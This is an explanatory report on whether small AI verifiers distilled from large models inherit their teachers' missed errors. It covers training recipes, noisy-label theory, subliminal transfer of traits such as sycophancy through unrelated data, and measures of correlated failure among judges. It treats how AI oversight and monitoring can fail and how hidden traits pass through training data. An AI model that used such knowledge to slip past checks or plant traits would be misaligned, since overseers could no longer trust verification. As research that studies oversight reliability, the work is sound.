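# Do small verifiers distilled from large models inherit their teacher's blind spots?

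## What is a distilled verifier, and what would it mean for it to inherit a blind spot?

A verifier is an AI model that decides whether the output of another model, called the generator, is correct or acceptable. The output may be a mathematical proof, a change to a program or an answer to a customer. Some verifiers return only yes or no. A critic also explains what is wrong, and a judge scores the output or picks the better of two.

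A distilled verifier is a small verifier (the student) trained on the verdicts and critiques of a large one (the teacher). This method is common and takes few resources, but if the teacher overlooks some kind of mistake, the student may learn to overlook it too.

### Why developers want a small verifier

Every check costs money, and a deployed system produces many outputs to check. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark for web programming, compared three judges from Anthropic's Claude family. The largest, Opus 4.5, cost $4.66 per sample, and the smallest, Haiku 4.5, cost $1.02. Haiku's scores correlated less strongly with human scores (0.76 to 0.81, against 0.93 to 0.96 for Opus). Distillation is meant to recover some of the larger model's quality while keeping the smaller model's low price.

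Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, distilled a critic for coding agents, which are models that work through a programming task by issuing commands. The critic reads the agent's work every few steps and comments on it. Agent and critic together cost $0.17 to $0.27 per task with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, and $0.03 to $0.04 with a distilled critic of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But the small critic helped less. One agent, Qwen3-32B, solved 8.8% of the tasks alone, 13.8% with the small critic and 26.8% with Opus.

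Speed is another reason to use a small verifier. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that evaluated 5,000 pairs of answers in three minutes on eight graphics processors. At that rate a developer can check every output instead of a sample. A model that runs on the developer's own machines also keeps private data in house, and no outside company can change it without notice.

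### How the training works

The recipe has stayed much the same since JudgeLM, and the coding critic shows each step of it.

Gandhi and colleagues first ran two coding agents on 500 tasks, pausing them every five steps to prompt the teacher, Opus 4.6, for a critique. The prompt listed 12 categories of error, including needless repetition, misreading the problem and inadequate checking. For each category, Opus had to mark whether the error was present and, if so, give evidence and a fix. It then gave an overall status and a sentence or two of guidance.

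The researchers then removed empty responses and ones that broke the format. They kept the rest whether or not the agent went on to solve the task, because they reasoned that success depends more on the agent than on the critic. One of their two training sets held 4,532 examples.

Last, they fine-tuned the student, which means that they continued the training of an existing small model on the new examples. If z is the record of the agent's work and f\* is the teacher's critique of it, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to maximise the average of

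log P_θ(f\* | z),

the log-probability that the student assigns to the teacher's exact words. Nothing in that expression depends on whether the critique was right. A later round of training improved the guidance by having a judge pick the best and worst of ten critiques from the student, but the judge was Opus again. Gandhi and colleagues list it as a limitation that their critics inherit the limits of the teacher's supervision, though they did not measure which misses carried over.

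Other developers check more than the format. The recipe in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) discards an example when the teacher's verdict on the final answer disagrees with a rule-based check. That check supplies a gold label, which is a verdict on correctness from a source independent of the models, such as an answer key, a test run or an expert. *IF-CRITIC* (2025) describes a filter that relies mostly on models. Other models vet each critique, rules check things such as word counts, and a majority vote among several critiques decides the verdict. Some developers use distillation only as a first stage of training. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026), a critic of 4 billion parameters first imitated a stronger model, partly because it produced malformed outputs without that stage. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for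 good ones.

Distilled verifiers vary a lot in how closely they match their teachers. The coding critic matched its teacher's error categories fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.74 on average and 0.91 for needless repetition. In *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter student failed to reproduce the verdicts of a deployed evaluator of test questions, and did worst on fill-in-the-blank items. A student can also outperform its teacher. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) reports that critics trained on about 11,000 critiques written by Google's Gemini judged machine-learning proposals with 62% and 65% accuracy, compared with 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompted without any training. Because the training method does not guarantee inheritance, it has to be tested for in each case.

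### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs it passes, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. The names differ between papers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) calls accepting a flawed proof a "false negative". *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) calls the overall false acceptance rate the "blind-spot rate".

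Large models often accept wrong answers and reject correct ones, so a distilled verifier could inherit either error from its teacher. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. Seven were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

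Inheritance mainly concerns false acceptance, because a false rejection tends to get noticed when someone reworks the output or a stronger model checks it, whereas a wrongly accepted answer is delivered. Rajput and colleagues studied a system in which a cheap model answers questions and a verifier sends doubtful answers to a better model. About 3% of delivered answers were wrong according to the verifier, but the error rate measured against the answer key ranged from 14% to 32% over the rounds of the experiment. A second verifier is useful when it catches errors the first one passed, which a student cannot do if it misses the same errors as its teacher. In the training data, moreover, an error the teacher missed shows up only as a critique that does not mention it.

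False rejections can be passed on too. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used judges' verdicts as the reward while training models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In one case, the 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that the model answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had known before and had not been trained on. The judge's tendency to reject answers to one kind of question carried over to new questions, though its verdicts on single answers hardly did. This is only suggestive for distilled verifiers, because the trained model was a generator and learned from rewards instead of written critiques.

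### Error classes and blind spots

An error class is a group of mistakes of one kind, such as arithmetic slips or unsupported assumptions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of one class, steps that rely on an unproved statement, from a flawed proof of an olympiad problem. An early lemma establishes that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma relies on the stronger claim that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the early lemma but has mixed signs. The later step reads smoothly, and a verifier catches the fault only by going back to compare what the proof uses with what it established.

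Verifiers do miss errors of roughly this kind. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a cheap proof verifier and the larger GPT-5.4 disagreed on 17 solutions. Ten of these left out an important reasoning step, and the cheap verifier had accepted them. Naik and colleagues studied how such misses happen and found GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, inventing the missing justification itself and then approving the proof.

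A blind spot is a class of errors for which a verifier's false acceptance rate is high and stays high when the check is repeated. Suppose a verifier has a 30% chance of missing any error in some class, independently on each check. Five checks would all miss a given error only about 0.2% of the time (0.3 to the fifth power), so repeating the check would catch almost all of these errors. But if the verifier misses the same 30% of errors on every run, five checks are no better than one.

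Whether a class of errors counts as a blind spot can also depend on how the prompt is worded. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the faults in 140 flawed proofs. At least one of a set of 12 prompts exposed the true error in all but three of the proofs. The model could therefore find these errors, but it often missed them when given a general grading prompt. A student trained on verdicts from a general prompt may therefore learn to miss errors that its teacher can find when prompted differently.

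A pattern in a verifier's misses can look like a blind spot without proving where the misses came from. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed a judge that monitored an ordering assistant for food and drink. It caught faults visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic, but let through faults that span several turns, such as a wrong shopping cart. The judge's notes often described these multi-turn faults, but its scoring scheme had no category for them, so 113 of 114 such notes ended up under "brand voice". The system that blocked bad conversations also did not use the scores.

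### Which models are related, and how

Three different pairings of models come up in this subject, and people often run them together.

Inheritance concerns whether a student verifier misses the same errors as its teacher. A separate question is whether a verifier misses the mistakes that a related model makes when generating text. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of this in medicine, where a GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text containing errors that models of that family fail to recognise. When a developer stacks verifiers or has them vote, it also matters whether they miss the same errors as each other, since two that do give little more protection than one.

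Suppose that, in one system, a teacher model T writes a proof that relies on an unproved statement, because T judges the statement to be correct. A student verifier trained on T's verdicts, which accept such steps, accepts the proof. The developer then has T check the proof as a second opinion, and T accepts it too. Both approvals may result from the same weakness in T.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways two models can be related, which this report collectively calls lineage. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs, or both can belong to one family, with a common architecture and overlapping training data. Li and colleagues measured whether judges favour the outputs of models trained on text from a model related to the judge. Such a preference is different from missing errors, because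 a judge could prefer a related model's style and still catch every mistake in its text.

A distilled verifier usually has two lines of descent, one from its teacher and one from the small model that it started as. The critic that Gandhi and colleagues built is a Qwen model taught by Claude, and two of the agents it steered were themselves Qwen models. If such a critic missed an error, either line could be responsible. The choice of generator helps to separate the explanations:

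| T's student checks the work of | Tie between verifier and generator | Possible sources of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| T itself | Verifier learned from the generator | T's verdicts, errors that look right to T and its student, small size |
| Another model of T's family | Looser tie, through T | The same, probably weaker on the second count |
| Another student of T | Both learned from T | T's verdicts, habits that both took from T, small size |
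| A model unrelated to T or to the student's base model | None by design | T's verdicts, small size, errors that are hard for any model |

The last row gives the cleanest test of inheritance, because it removes the tie to the generator.

### What the claim predicts

Small verifiers make many mistakes, whichever model taught them. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested verifiers on picking a successful attempt at a computer task out of 32. A model with 9 billion parameters closed only 28% of the gap between picking at random and always picking a success where one existed. Naik and colleagues found that smaller proof verifiers accepted flawed proofs more often than frontier models did, by 13.3 percentage points on average, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct proofs. We should therefore expect a small student to accept too many flawed proofs because of its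 size.

If a student inherits its teacher's blind spots, its misses should fall in the teacher's error classes more than the student's size alone would explain. The natural comparison is with the same small model trained to verify without that teacher, on gold labels or on another teacher's judgments. Distillation may well lower the student's false acceptance rate overall, but if the inheritance claim is right, the rate should fall least, or rise, in the classes where the teacher has blind spots.

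An example from particle physics illustrates what such inheritance would look like. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise sprays of particles from top quarks. They paired six teachers with five students and compared each distilled student with the same student trained without a teacher. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's false acceptances than the undistilled one did. When two teachers disagreed about a spray that did not come from a top quark, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added. Because these classifiers handle particle data and write no critiques, they provide little evidence about how common inheritance is among language models.

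It would count against the claim if the small model missed the same errors at the same rate when trained without the teacher, if swapping the teacher left the student's misses unchanged, or if the student regularly caught errors in the classes where its teacher passes them. High agreement between student and teacher is weak evidence either way, since two unrelated verifiers that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of yes-or-no verdicts. Zhu and colleagues reported agreement of more than 90% between their judges and the teacher, GPT-4, but a mistake copied from GPT-4 raises that score. Testing the claim therefore requires gold labels produced without the teacher.

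## How does a teacher's miss get into the student?

Suppose a teacher approves a solution that contains an error. The developer adds the solution and its verdict, "correct", to the training set, where the pair looks like any of the thousands of others.

Training then raises the probability that the student assigns to "correct" after this solution. Because the same parameters process every input, training on this example also makes "correct" more likely after similar solutions, including others with the same kind of error. If the teacher approved most of those too, they reinforce the change, but if it rejected most of them, their combined effect outweighs that of the one mistaken example.

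A short calculation shows where this ends. Take a group of solutions that the student cannot tell apart, and let q be the share that the teacher approved. If the student approves them with probability p, the average log-likelihood of the stored verdicts is

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is largest when p = q. With enough data, then, the student learns the teacher's approval rate for every group of solutions it can recognise.

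*Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) gives a small example of errors passing to a model through its training data, though the model was a generator, not a verifier. Each kind of failure in the fine-tuned model already appeared in its synthetic training data. This was a single run, and the study did not test whether the model stayed reliable where its data was right, so the cause remains unsettled.

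### Random and systematic misses

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which fall unpredictably across items, from systematic errors, which recur whenever an item has a certain feature. Distillation affects the two very differently.

Suppose a teacher misses a random 10% of the errors in class A and 90% of those in class B. The student learns these rates, so it gives "correct" a probability of 0.1 for a class A error and 0.9 for a class B error. If it approves anything that scores above 0.5, it catches every error in class A and none in class B. The student therefore does better than its teacher on class A, but it inherits the blind spot on class B and does slightly worse there than the teacher, which caught 10% of those errors.

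A student may inherit a blind spot even if it outperforms its teacher overall. In a test with 900 class A errors and 100 class B errors, the teacher would miss 90 of each, or 18% of the total. The student would miss all 100 class B errors and no others, or 10%. A developer who looked only at the totals would see a real improvement, but not that every remaining miss was in class B.

The result depends on how the developer turns the student's probabilities into verdicts. If the developer samples verdicts from them instead of using a threshold of 0.5, the student repeats the teacher's miss rates of 10% and 90%. A higher threshold could catch class B errors. If the teacher approves 98% of correct solutions, the student scores those at 0.98 and class B errors at 0.90, so a threshold of 0.95 separates them. But the developer would need gold labels to choose that threshold, and a real student's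 scores may be too noisy for such a narrow gap.

It also matters whether the teacher's misses in class A follow a pattern. Suppose class A is arithmetic slips and the teacher misses them mainly near the end of long solutions. The student can then learn this smaller blind spot within class A too. Whether the student inherits a blind spot depends on the teacher's miss rate on each kind of input the student can distinguish, and these kinds may not match the classes people have named.

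### When wrong labels wash out

Research on learning from noisy labels gives the exact condition. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, write E(x)ᵢⱼ for the probability that an input x with true label i receives label j. If every input has one definite true label, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones if and only if, at every x,

E(x)ᵢᵢ > E(x)ᵢⱼ for every wrong label j.

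The true label must be more common than each wrong label. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) gives the same condition for the simpler case in which noise depends only on the true label.

This is weaker than requiring most labels to be right. With ten possible labels and mistakes spread evenly over the other nine, the true label can still be the most common when almost 90% of labels are wrong. In a simulation with handwritten digits, learning broke down at about that point. A yes-or-no verifier has only one possible wrong label, so all the mistakes go to it, and the true label stops being the most common once 50% of labels are wrong.

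Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues also measure how much a noisy label reveals about the true one. For two labels their measure is

(noisy probability − ½) / (true probability − ½),

with negative values counted as zero. In the example above, every flawed solution is truly "wrong" with probability 1. The teacher says so with probability 0.9 in class A, which gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In class B it says so with probability 0.1, and the measure is zero. If the measure is zero on a share ε of all inputs, no method that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, however much data it gets. More judgments from the same teacher therefore do not cure class B.

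More data helps when the measure, κ, is low but positive. The part of the bound that shrinks with data is proportional to 1/(κ√n), where n is the number of examples. If a teacher misses 40% of some class, κ is 0.2, and by this formula the student needs about 16 times as many examples as for class A. In theory, a student can overcome a teacher's miss rate of just under half with enough data, but it may still have a blind spot if it trains on only a few thousand critiques.

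In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed a small model trained on a large model's labels and derived nearly the same condition, with an added safety margin when the teacher gives one label per item. On all six text-classification tasks they tested, such students did better than the large model prompted with a few examples. On one, sorting questions by what they ask about, the large model scored 77.2% and the student 81.0%, but a small model trained on the true labels scored 97.8%. The student had therefore removed some of the label errors and kept many others.

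### Where the condition fails

A blind spot with a miss rate above one half breaks the condition by definition, but a rate below one half doesn't guarantee that the student will avoid the teacher's errors. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) analyses a simplified setting in which teacher and student have the same form and the teacher learns from corrupted labels. For a middle range of corruption rates, the student gets everything right while the teacher does not. Above that range, but still below 50%, both reproduce the corrupted labels.

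Large networks can also memorise individual wrong labels. When Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained an entire image network on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise increased, while the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on fixed features barely fell. Fine-tuning all of a student's parameters for many passes over the data is closer to training the entire network.

The more serious problem is that a teacher's mistakes depend on the input. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) found that classifiers tolerate evenly spread label noise up to a tipping point, but lose accuracy at low noise levels when the noise depends on the input's features. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) tested BERT, an early language model, with both kinds of noise. Random noise that made 70% of labels wrong lowered accuracy by about 10% on one dataset. On Hausa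 text, automatic labelling that got about half the labels wrong lowered accuracy by up to 35%.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared random label errors with a large model's errors in training something close to a distilled verifier, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect claims that a source text does not support. The model was 72.7% accurate when trained on human-verified labels, 73.2% when 15% of the labels were randomly flipped, and 70.1% when the labels came from a large-model judge. The judge's labels reduced accuracy more than the random flips did, as expected, but the differences are small. On F1, the random flips did slightly more damage, scoring 0.631 against 0.643 for the judge's labels and 0.663 for clean labels. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that noise tied to the content does the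 harm, but in their results they report no significant difference. I would not put much weight on this experiment in either direction.

### When each question has only one label

Averaging requires many similar examples. A student trained on a single answer per question has nothing to average over and may simply memorize the teacher's answers.

Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, studied this with facts about parents and their children. Language models often know a fact in only one direction. For example, they can name a famous person's parent but not that parent's child. The researchers wanted small students that could name the child. For each parent, they took candidate children from a fixed list of names, had four frozen teachers score the candidates, and trained a student on the winner.

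They compared two ways of scoring. The first measured how probable the child's name was after "[parent]'s child is", with and without a correction for common names. The second reversed the question and measured how probable the parent's name was after "[child]'s parent is". For the actress Susana Dosamantes, the first method picked Diego Luna without the correction and Odiseo Bichir with it. The second picked the recorded child, Paulina Rubio.

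| How the teachers scored candidates | Correct labels | Student's accuracy | Labels the student reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the question, uncorrected | 53.6% | 53.1% | 97.7% |
| Direction of the question, best fixed correction | 75.2% | 74.0% | 97.4% |
| Question turned around | 90.7% | 88.9% | 97.7% |

The student here has 0.6 billion parameters, and the figures are based on its answers after each was matched to the nearest name on the list. Without that matching, accuracy was lower (78.0% for the turned-around question). The students reproduced over 97% of the selected labels, whether about half or nine in ten of those labels were right. Their accuracy followed that of the labels, and they corrected almost none of the wrong ones.

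Seo and Lim tested factual recall rather than critique, and they tested the students on the same questions whose labels the students had trained on. The study therefore shows faithful copying but doesn't show what happens on new items, which are what a verifier has to judge. Their finding that the same teachers gave much better labels when asked differently is more useful for verifiers. Part of what looks like a teacher's blind spot may come from how the question is asked, as it did when GPT-OSS-120B checked proofs. Neither direction of asking was better for every fact, and the advantage reversed when the parent was the famous one.

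Faithful copying also limits how much a developer gains from a vote among several students of one teacher. *Augur* (2026) proves that the vote's accuracy approaches the teacher's as the students copy the teacher more closely. If three students each independently reproduce the teacher's answer 97% of the time, all three return it 91% of the time.

### What the critique adds to the verdict

The student trains on the teacher's full critique, which may run to several hundred words, and not just on its one-word verdict. When the teacher misses an error, it may write that the faulty step follows from an earlier lemma, or supply the missing argument itself before approving the proof, as Naik and colleagues saw GPT-OSS-120B do. A student that imitates this text learns to explain such gaps away, and it could do the same with errors the teacher would have caught.

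*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a manual inspection of 50 critiques written by GPT-4o found inaccuracies in roughly 20%, including missed errors, objections to correct steps and imprecise explanations.

A teacher can reach the correct verdict with a flawed critique. Suppose a solution contains two errors and the teacher finds only one. The verdict "wrong" matches the answer key, so the example passes a check on verdicts, but the critique still teaches the student to overlook the second error. The recipe for the small judge in *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) carries a different risk. Its developers prompted a model to write critiques arguing for a verdict fixed in advance, then removed critiques that did not match their verdict. A fluent but bad argument for the right verdict would pass that filter.

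### Which examples the student sees

A student has little chance of learning to catch a type of error that is missing from its training data. One way to fill the gaps is to plant errors in correct text, but a model asked to plant them will tend to produce types it can describe, which are less likely to include the types it misses.

Planted errors are also much easier to find than natural ones. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on a benchmark of errors that a model had produced on request. On two benchmarks of naturally occurring errors, detectors trained separately on each reached only 0.671 and 0.663. Good results on planted errors are therefore weak evidence about blind spots.

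Even training data that closely covers the natural errors may not be enough. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the researchers trained a generator on about 100,000 faulty steps in multiplication problems. These included nearly all the errors found in 100 of the generator's own attempts, yet it did not learn to correct itself. The study tested self-correction, so the result may not apply to a separate verifier.

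Selecting training examples can pass on a trait even if nobody edits them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with pairs of answers, one marked as better. The researchers kept the pairs whose preferred answer became relatively more likely when a model received a biasing prompt, such as one that encouraged flattery. Students trained on these pairs became more sycophantic than students trained on a random subset, including students from a different model family. The researchers selected for this effect deliberately, and it is much less clear whether a developer's ordinary choice of examples has a similar effect.

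### Filters that share the teacher's blind spot

Developers often have the teacher judge each item several times and keep the majority verdict. In the example above, a majority vote over five independent checks reduces the share of class A errors labelled "correct" from 10% to 0.9%, but raises the share for class B from 90% to 99.1%. The vote removes most of the teacher's occasional accurate verdicts on class B errors, which were the only evidence in the data that something was wrong there.

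*Towards Label-Free Biological Reasoning Synthetic Dataset Creation via Uncertainty Filtering* (2025) shows that keeping only the reasoning on which a model was consistent and confident gave more accurate training data than keeping everything. *SAGE* (2026) argues that on medical questions, a model with a gap in its knowledge may repeatedly give the same wrong answer, which then passes the filter. Filtering may therefore raise a dataset's overall accuracy while making the remaining errors more uniform.

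A filter also changes the mix of examples. Filtering for quality can leave data concentrated on certain tasks and error patterns, so *FaithLens* (2025), a recipe for a detector of unsupported claims, includes a separate step to preserve diversity. Gold labels would expose the wrong verdicts in class B, but they would not by themselves restore an error class that an earlier filter removed.

### A shared starting model and subliminal learning

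All the routes so far depend on what the training data contains about errors. A student may also pick up its teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They delete every reply that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest without the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. The student now names cats more often. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and an open Qwen model, but not when the teacher and student started from different initial weights.

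A calculation for very small changes shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose the student and teacher start from the same parameters, and let Δ be the change that gave the teacher its trait. If J describes how the model's outputs on number lists respond to its parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is |JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the data is about. A student with other starting weights has a different J, and the argument no longer applies.

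Later work disagrees about how strict this requirement is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated open models, in either direction. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a form of transfer that was just as strong between separately trained models, and attributes it to similarities in how such models represent words. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested many pairings of small models. With number lists, they compared each student with the most biased of the control students, which had learned from an unbiased teacher:

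| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |

The gain is in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. So the effect doesn't require shared starting weights, but it was usually slight without them.

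The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that the student expressed a preference for wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% when the prompt was empty, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The effect vanished when they fine-tuned all of the model's parameters instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues did find it with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

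A verifier might inherit a blind spot this way, because a judge's verdicts alone can pass a trait to a student. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a biased judge choose between number lists written by a neutral student. Training on those choices shifted the student's favourite animal, although the effect was uneven across animals. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores as rewards and established transfer in 17 of 46 valid set-ups. The shifts were tiny, typically a change of about 7% in the relative likelihood of two animal names, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge and student came from different model families.

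These experiments measured preferences, such as for particular animals, rather than missed errors, and in the last two the student was a generator. The usual distilled verifier is also unlikely to show the effect, because a student much smaller than its teacher cannot start from the same weights. A shared starting point may not be needed when the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next word. Tang and colleagues found transfer this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, with no consistent advantage for a shared starting point. However, much of the transfer seemed to happen openly, through the probabilities of the animal names themselves.

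I suspect subliminal learning adds little to inheritance in most distilled verifiers, because the student can already learn the blind spot directly from the teacher's verdicts on flawed work. Subliminal learning would matter if a developer deleted every class B example from the training data and assumed that this removed the blind spot.

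## How is shared failure measured?

To find out whether a student has picked up its teacher's misses, researchers can give both verifiers the same wrong outputs and count how often the two pass the same ones. Suppose they use 100 solutions known to be wrong and get these results:

| | Student passes | Student rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Teacher rejects | 16 | 54 | 70 |
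| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If the misses were unrelated, the student would pass about 40% of any group of these solutions, including the 30 that the teacher passed. The two would then share about 12 misses, but they share 24. A developer who added the student as a second check would catch 6 of the teacher's 30 misses instead of about 18.

### Three ways to summarise the table

The simplest measure is the share of the teacher's misses that the student repeats, which is 24/30, or 80%. This means little without a base rate, because a student that passed every solution would repeat all of the teacher's misses. The base rate here is the student's miss rate on all the solutions, which is 40%. The student missed only 16/70, or 23%, of the errors that the teacher caught.

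The phi correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation applied to yes-or-no outcomes. If t and s are the miss rates of teacher and student, and b is the share of solutions that both miss, then

φ = (b − ts) / √(t(1 − t) s(1 − s)).

The numerator is the rate of shared misses minus the rate expected if the verifiers missed errors independently, 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. The denominator is about 0.22, so φ is about 0.53. A value of 0 means the misses are uncorrelated, and 1 means the two verifiers miss exactly the same errors.

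Error consistency comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who used it to compare image-recognition networks with people. It starts from the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong, here 0.24 + 0.54 = 0.78. Independent verifiers with the same miss rates would reach ts + (1 − t)(1 − s) = 0.54. Error consistency is the excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

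κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.24 / 0.46 ≈ 0.52.

The two results are close because both formulas use the same excess, b − ts, and differ only in how they scale it. φ and κ are identical when the miss rates are equal, so the choice between them hardly matters for two verifiers with similar miss rates. Researchers still disagree about which to use. Geirhos and colleagues leave out correlation because they don't consider it a suitable measure of agreement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers φ and argues that κ mixes up how common errors are with how dependent they are.

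A bigger problem is that both measures are symmetric, whereas inheritance runs from teacher to student. Suppose a teacher misses 5 errors in 100 and its student misses 50, including all of the teacher's 5. Then φ is only 0.23 and κ only 0.10, because the student's 45 other misses count as disagreement. Small verifiers often miss many more errors than large ones, so a low correlation does not rule out inheritance. The share of the teacher's misses that the student repeats (100%, against its overall miss rate of 50%) is more informative, though with only five misses, a student that passed half of all errors at random would still repeat all five about 3% of the time.

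Small samples affect the other measures too. For unrelated verifiers, φ typically differs from zero by about 1/√n, where n is the number of items, which is 0.1 for 100 items and 0.22 for an error class with 20. For κ, Geirhos and colleagues simulated pairs of independent observers to estimate how much consistency arises by chance, because the interval in the original kappa paper was later shown to be wrong.

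### What CAPA adds

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) extends error consistency into a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). CAPA is designed for multiple-choice questions, where two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. The paper uses it to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves.

The calculation begins with observed agreement. For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to an option, then adds up these products over all the options:

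observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) × p₂(option).

This is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Next comes the agreement expected by chance. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that assign these probabilities to the correct option every time and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. With m options per question,

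expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1).

If the number of options varies, one averages 1/(m − 1) over the questions. The last step is the same as for error consistency:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models can have an error consistency of 1, the maximum, but a CAPA score of only about 0.32. This happens if both answer four-option questions with full confidence, get the same 60% right, and always choose different wrong answers on the other 40%. Their error consistency is 1 because they fail on exactly the same questions. Their CAPA score is lower because they give the same answer only when both are right, so observed agreement is 0.60, while expected agreement is 0.41.

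Most verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts, which have only one wrong option, so this advantage disappears for them. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA then equals error consistency if each verdict is treated as certain, and the table above gives 0.52 for both. CAPA can still add information by using probabilities. If a teacher gives a flawed proof a 51% chance of being correct and its student gives it 49%, their verdicts are opposite, but the student has hardly learned to catch the error. If the teacher gives it 99% and the student 51%, their verdicts match but their confidence is very different. CAPA's observed agreement is about 0.5 in both cases.

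CAPA computed from probabilities may also fail to reflect the verdicts a system actually uses. For example, if two identical copies of a verifier give the right verdict a probability of 0.7 on every item, observed and expected agreement are both 0.58, so CAPA is zero even though the copies are identical. That is sensible if the developer samples verdicts, since the copies would then err independently. But if the developer uses a threshold of 0.5, neither copy makes any errors.

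### Why unrelated verifiers fail together

A high score on any of these measures shows that two verifiers fail together, but not that one learned its misses from the other. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they did in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

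Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. After passing 200 random tests, each program ran on a million more. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests.

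Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed together on two of those. A fault in the gold program alone cannot explain these shared failures, because six programs agreed with it on every test.

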